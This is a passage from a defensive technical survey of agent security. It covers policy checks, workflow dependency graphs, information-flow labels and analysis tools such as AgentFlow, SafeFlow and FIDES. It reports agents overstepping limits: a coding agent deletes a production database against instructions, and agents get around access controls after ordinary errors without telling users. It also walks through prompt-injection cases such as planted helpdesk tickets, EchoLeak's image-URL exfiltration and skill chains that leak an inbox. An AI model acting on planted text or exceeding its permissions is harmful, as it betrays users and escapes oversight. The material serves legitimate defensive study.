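| Strict | An instruction in a prompt | Unsuitable, because code could do it |
| A complex instruction split into small parts | A model, with software that verifies each part and repeats it if necessary | Less random than a model alone |

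The helpdesk's rule about addresses is strict because code can check it by comparing the recipient with the customer's record. A rule against telling customers more than they need to know is fuzzy and takes judgement to apply.

Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user told it not to change anything. No attacker was involved. If the database had denied the agent permission to delete, the model's failure to follow the instruction would not have mattered. She also cites experiments by Jha, Triedman and colleagues in which agents ran into ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls, and in more than half of those cases it never told the user.

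Baracaldo also gives the example of a router prompt that Google's AI search summary suggested. The prompt tells one model to divide work among research, writing and coding agents, and never to share personal data. Only the model that the policy is supposed to restrain is then enforcing it. Baracaldo accepts that such instructions can guide a model, and that training can make it more reliable, but she counts the model and its instructions as a single layer of protection.

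Her paper is a survey and an argument, and it doesn't measure how much more often prompt rules fail than coded ones. The case for code is strong when the rule is strict, because code always gives the same call the same verdict. The case is weaker when a model wrote the rule. In Conseca, one of the systems she reviews, a model writes a policy for each task and code enforces it, so the code may reliably enforce a flawed policy.

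A rejection also has to stop the run. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested this with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests to a small language model. When a rejection at the input check ended the run, 18.5% of the harmful requests got through, compared with 46.0% when the system recorded the same rejections but carried on. In the second case, later checks and the model's own refusals presumably stopped the rest.

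### Checks that read altered or incomplete text

In the earlier example of the late-invoice ticket, the summarising step could turn the attacker's instruction into a statement that the customer receives invoices at an outside address. A policy check that reads the summary would find the proposed email consistent with it. To detect the problem, the check would need the original ticket, or at least a record that the address came from a ticket.

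*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less effective a defence is when it can't see earlier steps. It studies groups of agents that divide up a request: one retrieves sensitive material, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. The defence labels sensitive data and risky actions, and uses a model to reconstruct what each step is doing.

| What the defence could see | Harmful routes it reconstructed | Attack success rate |
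|---|---|---|
| The current step only | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| All earlier steps that fed into it | 89.2% | 12.4% |

In a related test, only three of the seven label types remained after one agent passed text to another or rewrote it. The attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, although the defence could still detect each risky action where it happened. Neither test isolates the effect of rewriting, but both suggest that a check at the end of a chain depends heavily on the information that reaches it.

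Missing context can also make a check too strict. Zhou and colleagues tested a final check that decided whether to release answers written from retrieved passages. When they withheld the passages from the check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and it blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%. The answers it released were about as faithful to the passages as before. That test concerned factual accuracy, so a check for planted instructions might fail differently.

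Even an exact copy of a tool call doesn't show why the model made it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, reviewed 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model run commands, edit files and send messages. They explain that prompt injection changes what the model tries to do before enforcement begins, so the policy engine receives what looks like a legitimate call. In four of the advisories, the injected text came from sources such as log headers and chat-channel descriptions, which developers had treated as plain information.

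A policy engine can block a call that its rules forbid outright, whatever led the model to make it, but it can't detect when a permitted call, such as an ordinary email, was made on an attacker's behalf. Suwansathit and colleagues' claim that a successful injection can make the policy irrelevant is therefore too broad. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the model's context window, compared with 77 for the engine that decides which commands may run. These counts of reported flaws don't show which kind does more damage.

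In one reported case, a malicious skill posed as a tool for stock-market data and led the agent to tell users that they had to install another program. Anyone who installed it would have run the attacker's software themselves, so OpenClaw would have had no tool call to check.

### When an earlier step picks the policy

A company may have too many policies to fit in a single check's prompt. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses 73 policies covering content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. When the prompt included all of them, only 23 of 1,000 test cases fitted within the check's normal length limit. A small classifier therefore works down a tree of categories to choose one policy before the system judges the action.

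The classifier chose the right policy 93.1% of the time overall, but only 80.5% of the time in cybersecurity. In a separate test of 200 cases, adding one intermediate level of categories to the tree reduced accuracy from 95% to 86%, and all the new errors were in cybersecurity.

Choosing the right policy didn't guarantee the right verdict. In 41 compliance cases, the classifier always found the correct policy, so a company that measured only the routing would have recorded a perfect score. But the check then reached the correct verdict in only 18 cases, compared with 33 when all 73 policies were in one long prompt.

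Other systems choose policies by recognising the user's intent or by comparing embeddings. Zhou and colleagues' router identified the correct intent, out of 77, for 82.7% of 2,002 banking questions. Some of its mistakes may have been harmless, since two intents can lead to the same handling. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit, applies the policy whose embedding is closest to the conversation. Baracaldo objects that this makes a decision random when it should be deterministic, and that similarity can't resolve a conflict between policies. For example, one policy might forbid an agent to send email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact.

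Where the router reads retrieved text, a planted ticket that can change a request's route could also move it to a more permissive policy.

Unfamiliar requests are another problem, because routers learn from past examples and attackers can try something new. *False Floors* tested routers that predict how likely each available model is to respond harmfully and send the request to the safest one. It measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case is rated riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.856 on requests from categories in the training data and 0.651 on requests from new categories.

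On unseen categories, the router mostly stopped distinguishing between requests. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, it sent every request to the one model that a developer would have picked from the training data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, even a perfect router that chose before the injection arrived would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. AgentDojo left little room for improvement because the safest model caused harm in only 0.2% of cases. These routers chose between models, so the exact figures don't carry over to choosing a policy, but a policy router also has to handle requests unlike its examples.

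Hu and colleagues limit the damage from routing errors by separating the policy tree from the decision to run a tool. Whether the action may go ahead depends on a second judgement, made without access to the chosen policy, so a routing mistake can't cause a tool call to be approved. The drawback is that editing a policy in the tree doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do, which an administrator might not expect.

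### Steps that pass separately

A check can read the original text and apply the right policy but still miss harm that arises only from a combination of steps. Xie and colleagues' tests of paired skills showed how agents can form such combinations. An orchestrator can also create them when it divides an ordinary-sounding request into subtasks.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain et al., AAAI symposium, 2026) gives an example from finance. An employee asks for a live feed of customer account data on a cloud dashboard so that board members can view it on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three steps: extract the records, reformat them for the dashboard, and publish them with automatic updates. Each step is routine, but together they put customers' personal data on an outside service without the approval that company policy requires. The employee has normal permissions, and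 nobody has planted malicious text.

To describe how such a plan gets past its checks, the researchers define a fragmentation score. For a plan P with steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, let f(Tᵢ) be the highest risk score that any classifier gives to step Tᵢ. Then

FS(P) = 1 − max f(Tᵢ)

If the classifiers block a step when its risk score reaches a threshold τ, then by definition every step passes when FS(P) is greater than 1 − τ. The formula has no term for how the steps connect, so it can't reflect that T₃ publishes the data extracted in T₁.

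Of 14 requests from finance, security and human resources, 10 produced plans that broke a policy. A model wrote the requests, and the researchers selected them partly for their ability to avoid filters, so 10 in 14 isn't the rate for ordinary office requests. The agents were also simulated.

According to the abstract, every step passed six families of classifier, but the detailed results are less uniform. Four classifiers flagged none of the 42 steps. A fifth flagged 16 of them, along with 7 of 24 harmless steps. The sixth, which examined whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 harmful plans but also all eight harmless ones. Several of these classifiers look for toxic language or prompt injection, so it isn't surprising that they missed a breach of data-protection rules.

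Ahad and colleagues argue that no improvement to step-by-step classifiers could close the gap, but their own results cast doubt on this. A language model working through the 14 plans with a checklist found a violation within a single step of each plan. The researchers conclude that much of the gap is between classifiers that react to wording and models that can reason about meaning.

They propose a model that judges the whole plan before any step runs, together with fixed rules that track where data goes. Together, the model and rules detected all 10 violating plans and flagged none of the eight harmless ones. The model's perfect score is partly guaranteed, because the researchers counted a plan as a confirmed attack only if that same model had labeled it unsafe. The data-flow rules were not used in that definition and caught 9 of the 10, which is better evidence that checking connections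 between steps helps.

SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow. It reduced the average attack success rate on four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%, while three existing guards left it at 27.5% to 45.7%. The agents completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 94% to 97% without it. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

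SafeFlow's view across agents may explain only part of this improvement. Dai and colleagues separated requests whose danger was visible in one place from those where it emerged only across several agents. GuardAgent, an existing guard, let through 4 to 5 percentage points more of the second group than of the first. But SafeFlow's lead over GuardAgent was nearly as large on the first group, where detecting the danger didn't require a view of the whole workflow.

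### What model-based checks add

Fixed rules can compare an address with a customer record, but they can't check whether a request makes sense for the task. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education, in which a task to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for the individual records of all students. The message had an accepted format and travelled between agents that were allowed to communicate, so the coded checks passed it. A model blocked the message after comparing it with a written description of the agent's role.

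MAS-Guard combines three kinds of check. Models inside each agent look for injected instructions and for actions the user didn't intend. Other models check messages between agents against the role descriptions. Code checks which agents may communicate, in what format and with what abilities. The table shows the results on six benchmarks when the agents used GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate |
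|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code only | 26.4% |
| Models that check messages against roles | 21.7% |
| Models inside each agent | 7.8% |
| Both kinds of model | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

With two other models behind the agents, the full system reduced the rate from about 31% to 4.2% for one model and 8.8% for the other. The agents' scores on harmless tasks, which started at 50% to 59%, fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

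Nearly half of the successful attacks on the unguarded GPT-5.6 Terra agents came from one benchmark, in which planted text only makes a model waste effort on needless reasoning. MAS-Guard stopped all of those attacks. On the other five benchmarks combined, it cut the attack success rate from about 23% to 7%, which is still a large improvement. The code did poorly because of what it checked. It didn't compare recipients or amounts with trusted records, so we can learn little from the experiment about coded rules that do.

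The best defence also varied by benchmark. FIDES, which keeps untrusted data away from the planning model much as CaMeL does, had lower attack success rates than MAS-Guard on two of the six benchmarks (1.2% against 11.0%, and 0% against 5.0%). But it scored lower than MAS-Guard on harmless tasks (43.3% against 48.4%) and did much worse on a benchmark of malicious tool use.

A policy check that runs before every action also delays every action. Jev-Guard is a small classifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and a full review takes about 240 milliseconds. In a test with simulated workplace tools, its reviews took an average of 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds when a general language model did the reviews. The agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the language model, a difference small enough to be chance. The test couldn't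 show a safety benefit for either guard, because the agents committed no detected violations even without one.

A model-based check doesn't always follow a change in the rules. When Hu and colleagues shortened a data retention limit from 90 days to 30, one of Jev-Guard's two outputs correctly changed to "unsafe" in all six affected cases, but the other remained "compliant" in all six. If developers connected only the second output to the rest of the system, the new limit would have no effect in these cases.

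Retrieved text can also mislead a guard that reads it. In SafeFlow's tests, text planted to influence the defending model raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to between 14.1% and 15.4%. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published filters, including several of the model-based guards that Baracaldo reviews.

MAS-Guard also depends on the application's owner to describe each agent's role accurately, because a harmful request can fall within a vague description. Owners can set a time limit for each check. If a check exceeds the limit, the current version records the timeout and lets the action proceed. Blocking the action would be safer for a sink such as outgoing email, but it would delay legitimate messages whenever the guard was slow.

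## Mapping the workflow as a graph

A policy check protects only the paths that pass through it. To find paths that bypass it, developers can draw the workflow as a graph whose nodes are the parts of the system and whose edges are the ways one part can affect another. They can then search for routes from text an outsider may have written to operations that could do harm.

### Drawing the map

Developers first list the nodes: every agent or other step that a model runs, and every prompt, model, tool, memory store and policy check.

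They then add two kinds of edge. A control edge from A to B means that A can cause B to run. A data edge from A to B means that text from A can reach B. The two often point in opposite directions. In the helpdesk, tool selection has a control edge to "read ticket", and a data edge carries the ticket's text back. A map with only control edges would show that the assistant can read tickets, but not that a ticket can influence what the assistant does next.

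Finally, they mark the sources and sinks. One tool can be both. For example, a web search brings in text written by strangers and sends a query, which may contain private details, to an outside company.

### Edges that are easy to miss

Some connections in a workflow don't appear in the code as ordinary function calls. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program with a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email once a person approves. One line of the program links them by naming the operations agent as a possible handoff, and another gives them a shared session, which stores their conversation.

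The handoff creates a control edge, because the research agent can pass the task on, and a data edge, because a message goes with it. The shared session adds a second data route, since the research agent writes to it and the operations agent reads from it. If developers filtered only the handoff message, text from a web page could still reach the operations agent through the session.

The graph also needs data edges from tool descriptions to tool selection. If the descriptions come from a publisher's server or a public library, that server or library is a source.

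Tools can also pass data to each other indirectly. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct links, where one tool's output becomes another's argument, from indirect links, where one tool writes to a file or database that another reads later. In the paper's example, an agent looks for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. The last tool may receive only the file's location, so its arguments don't show that the contents came from the web.

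### AgentFlow's dependency graph

AgentFlow builds this kind of map from source code, without running the program. It recognises 143 constructs, such as the lines that register a tool or declare a handoff, from five popular agent frameworks. It produces an agent dependency graph, which consists of three graphs that share the same nodes.

| Part | What its edges record | In the two-agent example |
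|---|---|---|
| Component graph | Which prompt, model, tools and memory belong to an agent, and which agent or tool a policy check applies to | The approval rule belongs to the email tool |
| Control-flow graph | Which agents and tools an agent may run, and any check on the way | Research agent → operations agent → approval → email tool |
| Data-flow graph | Where text from prompts, tool results, messages and memory can go | Web search → research agent → session → operations agent → email tool |

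AgentFlow can't predict whether the model will search the web or hand off the task, so it includes every transfer that the code permits.

Its prompt-to-tool query looks for prompts that could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. Let p be a prompt, a an agent and c a sensitive tool, and let ⇝ mean "can reach through one or more edges". The query reports the combination (p, a, c) if all of these hold:

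p ⇝ a in the data-flow graph
a ⇝ c in the control-flow graph
a → c is an edge that carries arguments

In the example, the user's request reaches the operations agent through the handoff. That agent can run the email tool and writes its arguments, so the query returns the request, the operations agent and the email tool. The research agent meets the first two conditions, because it can reach the email tool through the operations agent, but it fails the third because it doesn't write the tool's arguments.

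The query starts from prompts, so it would miss a planted web page that arrives as a search result. The data-flow graph contains that route, and developers can find it by running the same query from every tool that returns outside text.

The query also doesn't distinguish between paths with and without a check. In the example, it reports the path to the email tool even though a person has to approve every email. To find unprotected paths, developers can delete the policy checks and their edges from the control-flow graph and search again. Any sink that is still reachable has a path around the checks.

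### What AgentFlow found in open-source projects

Wang, Hou and their co-authors ran the query on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. It reported at least one risky path in 238 projects (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total, about 18 per affected project. A path led to a tool that sends data outside in 129 projects, to file access in 74, to database queries in 42 and to running commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one type of risky path.

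The rate was 1% for CrewAI projects, 3% for LangChain and LangGraph projects, 14% for those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and 18% for LlamaIndex projects. These differences may partly reflect how well AgentFlow recognises each framework's code.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but AgentFlow had wrongly marked the tool at its end as a sink. Thirteen of these involved file operations that didn't write or delete anything, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted tools such as calculators. But a tool that only reads files can still contribute to data theft if the same agent can send email.

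The researchers also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but in which AgentFlow had reported no risk, and found that it had missed one in nine of them. The causes included tools that the program attaches while running, and code that developers wrote themselves instead of using a framework's standard constructs. The paper doesn't give the total number of unreported agents with sensitive tools. If they greatly outnumber the reports, AgentFlow could have missed more risks than it found. The 4.4% figure is therefore the share of projects in which the query found something, and the share at risk may be much higher.

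In a sample of 60 projects, the median map had 17 nodes and 28 edges, small enough to check by hand. Across the whole collection, the median was 208 nodes and 206 edges. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Some of it may arise because, for the sample, the researchers sorted each tool's output into broad categories to compare AgentFlow with two older tools. AgentFlow recovered 1,222 data-flow edges from the sample, and the older tools recovered none.

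### Paths through the helpdesk

The helpdesk is small enough to map by hand. Suppose its developers have added a follow-up agent since the first version. When a case stays open, tool selection sends this agent a summary, and the agent emails the customer and adds a note to her record. The application also loads the customer's record into the prompts for tool selection and the follow-up agent.

| Kind of node | Nodes |
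|---|---|
| Steps that a model runs | Query rewriting, intent routing, tool selection, follow-up agent |
| Prompts | The customer's message, the instructions for each step, the tool descriptions |
| Model | One language model that all the steps share |
| Programs and tools | Retrieval, read ticket, search documents, update record, send email |
| Data stores | Tickets, web pages, conversation history, customer records |
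| Policy check | The "allow" or "block" step |

The control edges are:

- query rewriting → retrieval → intent routing → tool selection
- tool selection → policy check → each of the four tools
- tool selection → follow-up agent → send email and update record

The main data edges are:

- customer's message → query rewriting, intent routing and tool selection
- query rewriting → retrieval
- tickets and web pages → retrieval → intent routing and tool selection
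- tickets → read ticket → tool selection
- web pages → search documents → tool selection
- intent routing → tool selection
- tool selection → the arguments of all four tools, the follow-up agent and the conversation history
- conversation history → query rewriting
- update record → customer records → tool selection and follow-up agent
- follow-up agent → the arguments of send email and update record

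The developers attached the policy check to the tool selection step rather than to the tools, so the follow-up agent's calls bypass it. The table lists the routes from a planted ticket, each of which can end at either sink, "send email" or "update record". Loops allow unlimited paths, but all of them combine these routes.

| Route from the ticket's text | Check before the sink? |
|---|---|
| Retrieval → tool selection → sink | Yes |
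| Retrieval → intent routing → tool selection → sink | Yes |
| Read ticket → tool selection → sink | Yes |
| Retrieval → tool selection → conversation history → query rewriting → retrieval → tool selection → sink | Yes |
| Retrieval or read ticket → tool selection → update record → customer record → tool selection in a later session → sink | Yes, both times |
| Retrieval or read ticket → tool selection → follow-up agent → sink | **No** |
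| Retrieval or read ticket → tool selection → update record → customer record → follow-up agent → sink | **Only before the first change to the record** |

The follow-up agent can also write a planted claim into the customer's record without a check, and tool selection may read it months later. Moving the policy check to the two sinks would cover every route in the table and any new route to them that a future agent creates.

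A "yes" in the table means only that the call reaches a check. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, show why developers should also note how each part behaves. They studied 783 reports of faulty wiring in agent workflows and found that in about three quarters, the nodes and edges alone looked correct. In one kind of fault, the workflow asked a person for approval before any agent had produced something to approve. A map that only marked "approval" on that path would have looked safe. These were design mistakes, not attacks, but they could leave a path open to an attacker. The map should therefore record when each check runs, what text it reads and what happens if it times out.

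### The lethal trifecta as a property of paths

The three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and outward communication) are dangerous when paths connect them. Let u be an untrusted source, v a store of private data, s a sink that sends data out, and a a step that a model runs. The trifecta is present if

u ⇝ a, v ⇝ a and a ⇝ s

where the last path can carry text from a into what s sends. The untrusted text can then influence what the model does with the private data, and the sink can deliver that data to the attacker.

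One product may contain all three parts. Willison cites GitHub's official tool server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes. The parts can also be spread over several steps that each look safe. For instance, ChatGPT's browsing model had no access to the user's memories, but it wrote into a conversation that a model with that access then read. A list of each model's permissions would not have shown this connection, but a map with a data edge through the conversation would have.

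In the helpdesk, the paths meet at tool selection. Strangers can write tickets, other customers' tickets and records contain private data, and the assistant can send email. Willison also counts any web request, an image that loads from another site and a link for the user to click as outward channels. The assistant's written reply is therefore another sink if it can contain links or images, and it doesn't pass through the policy check because it isn't a tool call.

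Removing any one of the three paths prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. An attacker can use the path from a ticket to "update record" to change a customer's login address without sending any private data out, so developers need to search for that path separately.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, an automated search based on such rules. Its rules cover paths from private data to an unauthorised network send, from outside text to an agent's task, from code to a tool that can run it, and from manipulative content to memory. The search found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that the ClawHub registry had labelled clean.

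The researchers demonstrated a chain of two skills, one that read an Outlook inbox and one that sent email. The inbox held a confidential message about audit contracts and a message from the attacker. When the user asked the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed, the agent sent the confidential details to the attacker. The attacker knew which skills the user had installed, which a stranger usually wouldn't know.

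### AgentSecGraph, ChainFuzzer and NeuroTaint

Three other tools look for paths using different evidence. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which reads source code and builds a small graph around each sensitive operation. ChainFuzzer finds possible chains of tools in the code, then runs the agent to test them. NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, records what an agent does and afterwards traces the influence of outside text.

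| Tool | What it can see that the others may miss | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | Handoffs, shared memory and declared approvals across a whole project | Whether a path ever runs |
| AgentSecGraph | Code near an operation that replaces or validates its input | Links that the program creates elsewhere or while running |
| ChainFuzzer | Whether an agent can complete a chain, including one that passes through a file | How often ordinary requests would trigger it |
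| NeuroTaint | Influence on a real run, even if none of the source's wording remains | Risks on paths that no recorded run has taken |

Cui compares three tools that run the same kind of command. The first passes the agent's input to the command, the second replaces that input with a fixed value, and the third accepts it only if it is on a list of permitted values. A map that labeled each tool only as "runs commands" would not show these differences.

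AgentSecGraph identified 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories. It found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied value could reach the operation in 41% of cases, and signs of a check in 13%. The other 87% may have checks that it missed, because it looks mainly at nearby code. It had particular trouble with calls to external tools, which include most of what a helpdesk does. It found evidence that such a value could reach 11% of these calls, and signs of a check for 1%. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure, but the other 20 had protections or limits on their use. These 22 aren't a representative sample, but they show that a path to a powerful tool is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove there is a vulnerability.

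ChainFuzzer works backwards from tools that can do serious damage. In 20 popular agent applications with 998 tools, it found 2,388 possible chains and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities. The harmful input came from the user in 225 of the 365. Only the other 140 involved outside content, as an attack through a helpdesk ticket would.

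Wu and colleagues checked 740 of ChainFuzzer's edges by hand and found that 714 were real, but this check didn't measure how many real edges ChainFuzzer missed. Agents completed the intended chain in 27% of runs with ChainFuzzer's first version of a request, and in 95% after it revised the requests to fix what had gone wrong. The confirmed vulnerabilities therefore show what an agent can be led to do, but normal use might trigger them much less often.

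Looking at a log after a run does not remove this uncertainty. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a log of tool calls contains the nodes and their times, but never the data edges. The helpdesk's log may show that the assistant read a ticket and then sent an email, but not whether the ticket influenced the email.

NeuroTaint tries to recover the missing edges. It first checks the sink's arguments for the source's text or a paraphrase of it. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text. It also stores taint labels with anything the agent saves, so it can trace the text in later sessions.

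Half of the 400 test scenarios involved real influence. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, 187 of them correct, and missed 13 cases. FIDES raised 214, 108 of them correct. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory. Many of its false alarms came from output that merely covered the same topic as the source. Cai and colleagues designed these scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of influence, the two systems scored almost the same. NeuroTaint also works only after a run has ended, so it could help the helpdesk's developers trace a harmful email to a ticket but couldn't stop the email.

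### Paths that never run and paths that are missing

A map drawn from code includes many paths that an agent will never take. To measure how much this matters, the KnotScryer study built a simpler graph that connected any two skills with compatible data types. For 1,062 popular skills, that graph had more than a million edges. The researchers tested 500 of its candidate paths in three agent frameworks, and 18% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 44% in one framework and 1% in another.

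KnotScryer adds an edge only if the skills' files contain evidence that the agent can see the first skill's output and can supply the second skill's input. For example, a report that a skill writes to a private log doesn't count, because the agent can't pass it on. With the same model, attacks succeeded in 86% of tests on KnotScryer's 612 chains. The comparison isn't exact, because those chains came from the full collection of skills and KnotScryer had also filtered them with further checks. Among the popular skills, KnotScryer found only 13 chains, but all 13 worked in at least one framework.

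The helpdesk's developers can ask the same questions about each data edge. For instance, if code fills in an email's recipient from the customer's account, tool selection has no edge to that argument. A ticket could still influence the body of the email but couldn't change who receives it.

Missing paths are harder to notice. Code analysis can overlook tools, prompts and agents that a program adds at runtime. In the ServiceNow case, default settings let the orchestrator find a record-editing agent at runtime, although no developer had connected that agent to the one that read tickets. A map of only the connections developers wrote would have omitted the edge between the two agents.

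Chen and colleagues deal with this uncertainty in their analyser, APSIS, by assuming the worst. APSIS includes every possible next step listed in the code and treats an edge as unsafe if it can't work out where the edge leads. People drawing a map by hand can do the same by connecting an agent that discovers tools to every tool it could find. This adds some paths that will never run, but Wang and colleagues suggest using test runs to find out which paths an attacker could exploit. Developers can also check the application's logs for tool calls that the map doesn't allow, since any such call means the map is missing an edge.

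## Setting data permissions on the graph

After mapping where data can travel in the workflow, developers have to decide which of those paths to allow. The decision depends on whose access rights each step uses and whose text has influenced that step, but ordinary access control covers only the access rights.

### Whose authority a step uses

When the helpdesk updates a record, it could act with the rights of a service account (an account that belongs to software), the customer who is asking, or the person who wrote the ticket it has just read. The choice determines how much damage a planted ticket can do.

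| Rights in use | Records the assistant can change | What a planted ticket could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Every customer's | A change to any customer's login address |
| The customer asking | Her own | A change to her login address |
| The ticket's author | The author's own | Nothing the author couldn't do anyway |

The helpdesk currently uses a service account, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Running it with the customer's rights instead would protect everyone else, even if the customer herself types a malicious request. But she is allowed to change her own login address, so instructions in a stranger's ticket could still make the helpdesk change it. This approach also protects less when the person asking has broad rights, like the administrator in the ServiceNow case.

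Using the ticket author's rights would be safest, but this is hard to do directly because a model that has read a customer's message and three tickets is acting on text from several people.

### EchoLeak

An assistant can leak data even when it uses only the permissions of the person asking, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

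Several safeguards failed. A classifier for injected instructions did not detect text that read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links did not catch links written in one format. The page's security rules blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft service that could forward the request.

The access rights worked as intended throughout, limiting Copilot to what the employee could read. But they didn't control where that data could go afterwards, and they stayed the same even though the outsider's email was in the same prompt.

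Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents in the prompt, for example by putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models don't reliably respect such tags. Code outside the model can enforce the separation more firmly, but it needs a record of where each piece of data came from.

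### Integrity and confidentiality labels

Information-flow control keeps that record as labels. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which in the more detailed version lists the people who may read it. The helpdesk's developers might label their data like this:

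| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Company help articles | Trusted | Everyone |
| Web pages | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Tickets | Untrusted | The ticket's author and staff |
| The customer's message | Trusted | The customer and staff |
| The customer's record | Trusted, except for text from tickets | The customer and staff |

FIDES assumes the user is trusted. A helpdesk customer is a stranger to the company, so trusting her message is safe only if the tools run with her own access rights.

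When a step combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read it. The symbol for this operation is ⊔, called a join. If a model reads the customer's record and someone else's ticket, its output has the label

(T, {customer, staff}) ⊔ (U, {ticket author, staff}) = (U, {staff})

FIDES labels a model's output with the join of the labels on everything in its context, because there is no precise way to tell which passages influenced the output. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't remove the label, even when the summarising step turns a planted instruction into a false statement.

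### The rule for a tool call

Before a tool runs, code compares the labels with limits that the developers have set for that tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule in this form:

allow f(a₁, …, aₙ) if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here f is the tool, ℓ is the label of the context in which the model decided to call it, and ℓᵢ is the label of argument aᵢ. The limits are π_f for the decision and πᵢ for each argument. The symbol ⊑ means "no stricter than", so T ⊑ U. For lists of readers, S ⊑ R if everyone in R is also in S.

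Suppose the developers allow "send email" only when the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted and the recipient is allowed to read the body. The body can contain untrusted text, because otherwise the assistant could never quote a ticket.

A customer asks for last month's invoice, and the search returns only company articles. The context contains her message, the articles and her record, so the context's label is (T, {customer, staff}). The model writes the whole tool call from this context, so every part of the call takes the same label.

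In a second run, the search also returns a planted ticket, and the model tries to send the invoice to the ticket's author. The context label is now (U, {staff}).

| Part of the call | Limit | Invoice to the customer | Invoice to the ticket's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Trusted | T: passes | U: fails |
| Recipient | Trusted | T: passes | U: fails |
| Body | Recipient may read it | The customer is in {customer, staff}: passes | The author isn't in {staff}: fails |
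| Result | | **Allowed** | **Blocked** |

The reader check alone would have stopped this theft, but the integrity check is needed to stop a planted ticket from triggering a harmful change that sends no data out. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues require only one of the two checks to pass, so a user can deliberately share a private file with someone new as long as no untrusted text was in the context when the agent decided to send it.

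EchoLeak's image request would have failed both checks if Copilot had applied them. The context included an outsider's email, and the attacker's server was not a permitted reader of the internal files. But FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, and EchoLeak sent data out through a reply. Costa and colleagues note that developers can also check replies. Any assistant whose replies can load images needs that check.

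### One ticket can restrict everything after it

Suppose the search returns an ordinary old ticket, and the model correctly addresses the invoice to the customer. The context label is still (U, {staff}), so the rule blocks the email. It also blocks any later email or record update in that conversation, even though there has been no attack. This problem is called overtainting.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this approach reduces task completion on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. When they gave a basic GPT-4o agent labels and limits like those above, its average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% in tests without attacks.

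The main remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the planner, the model that chooses the tools. If the planner never reads the ticket, its decisions can stay trusted.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

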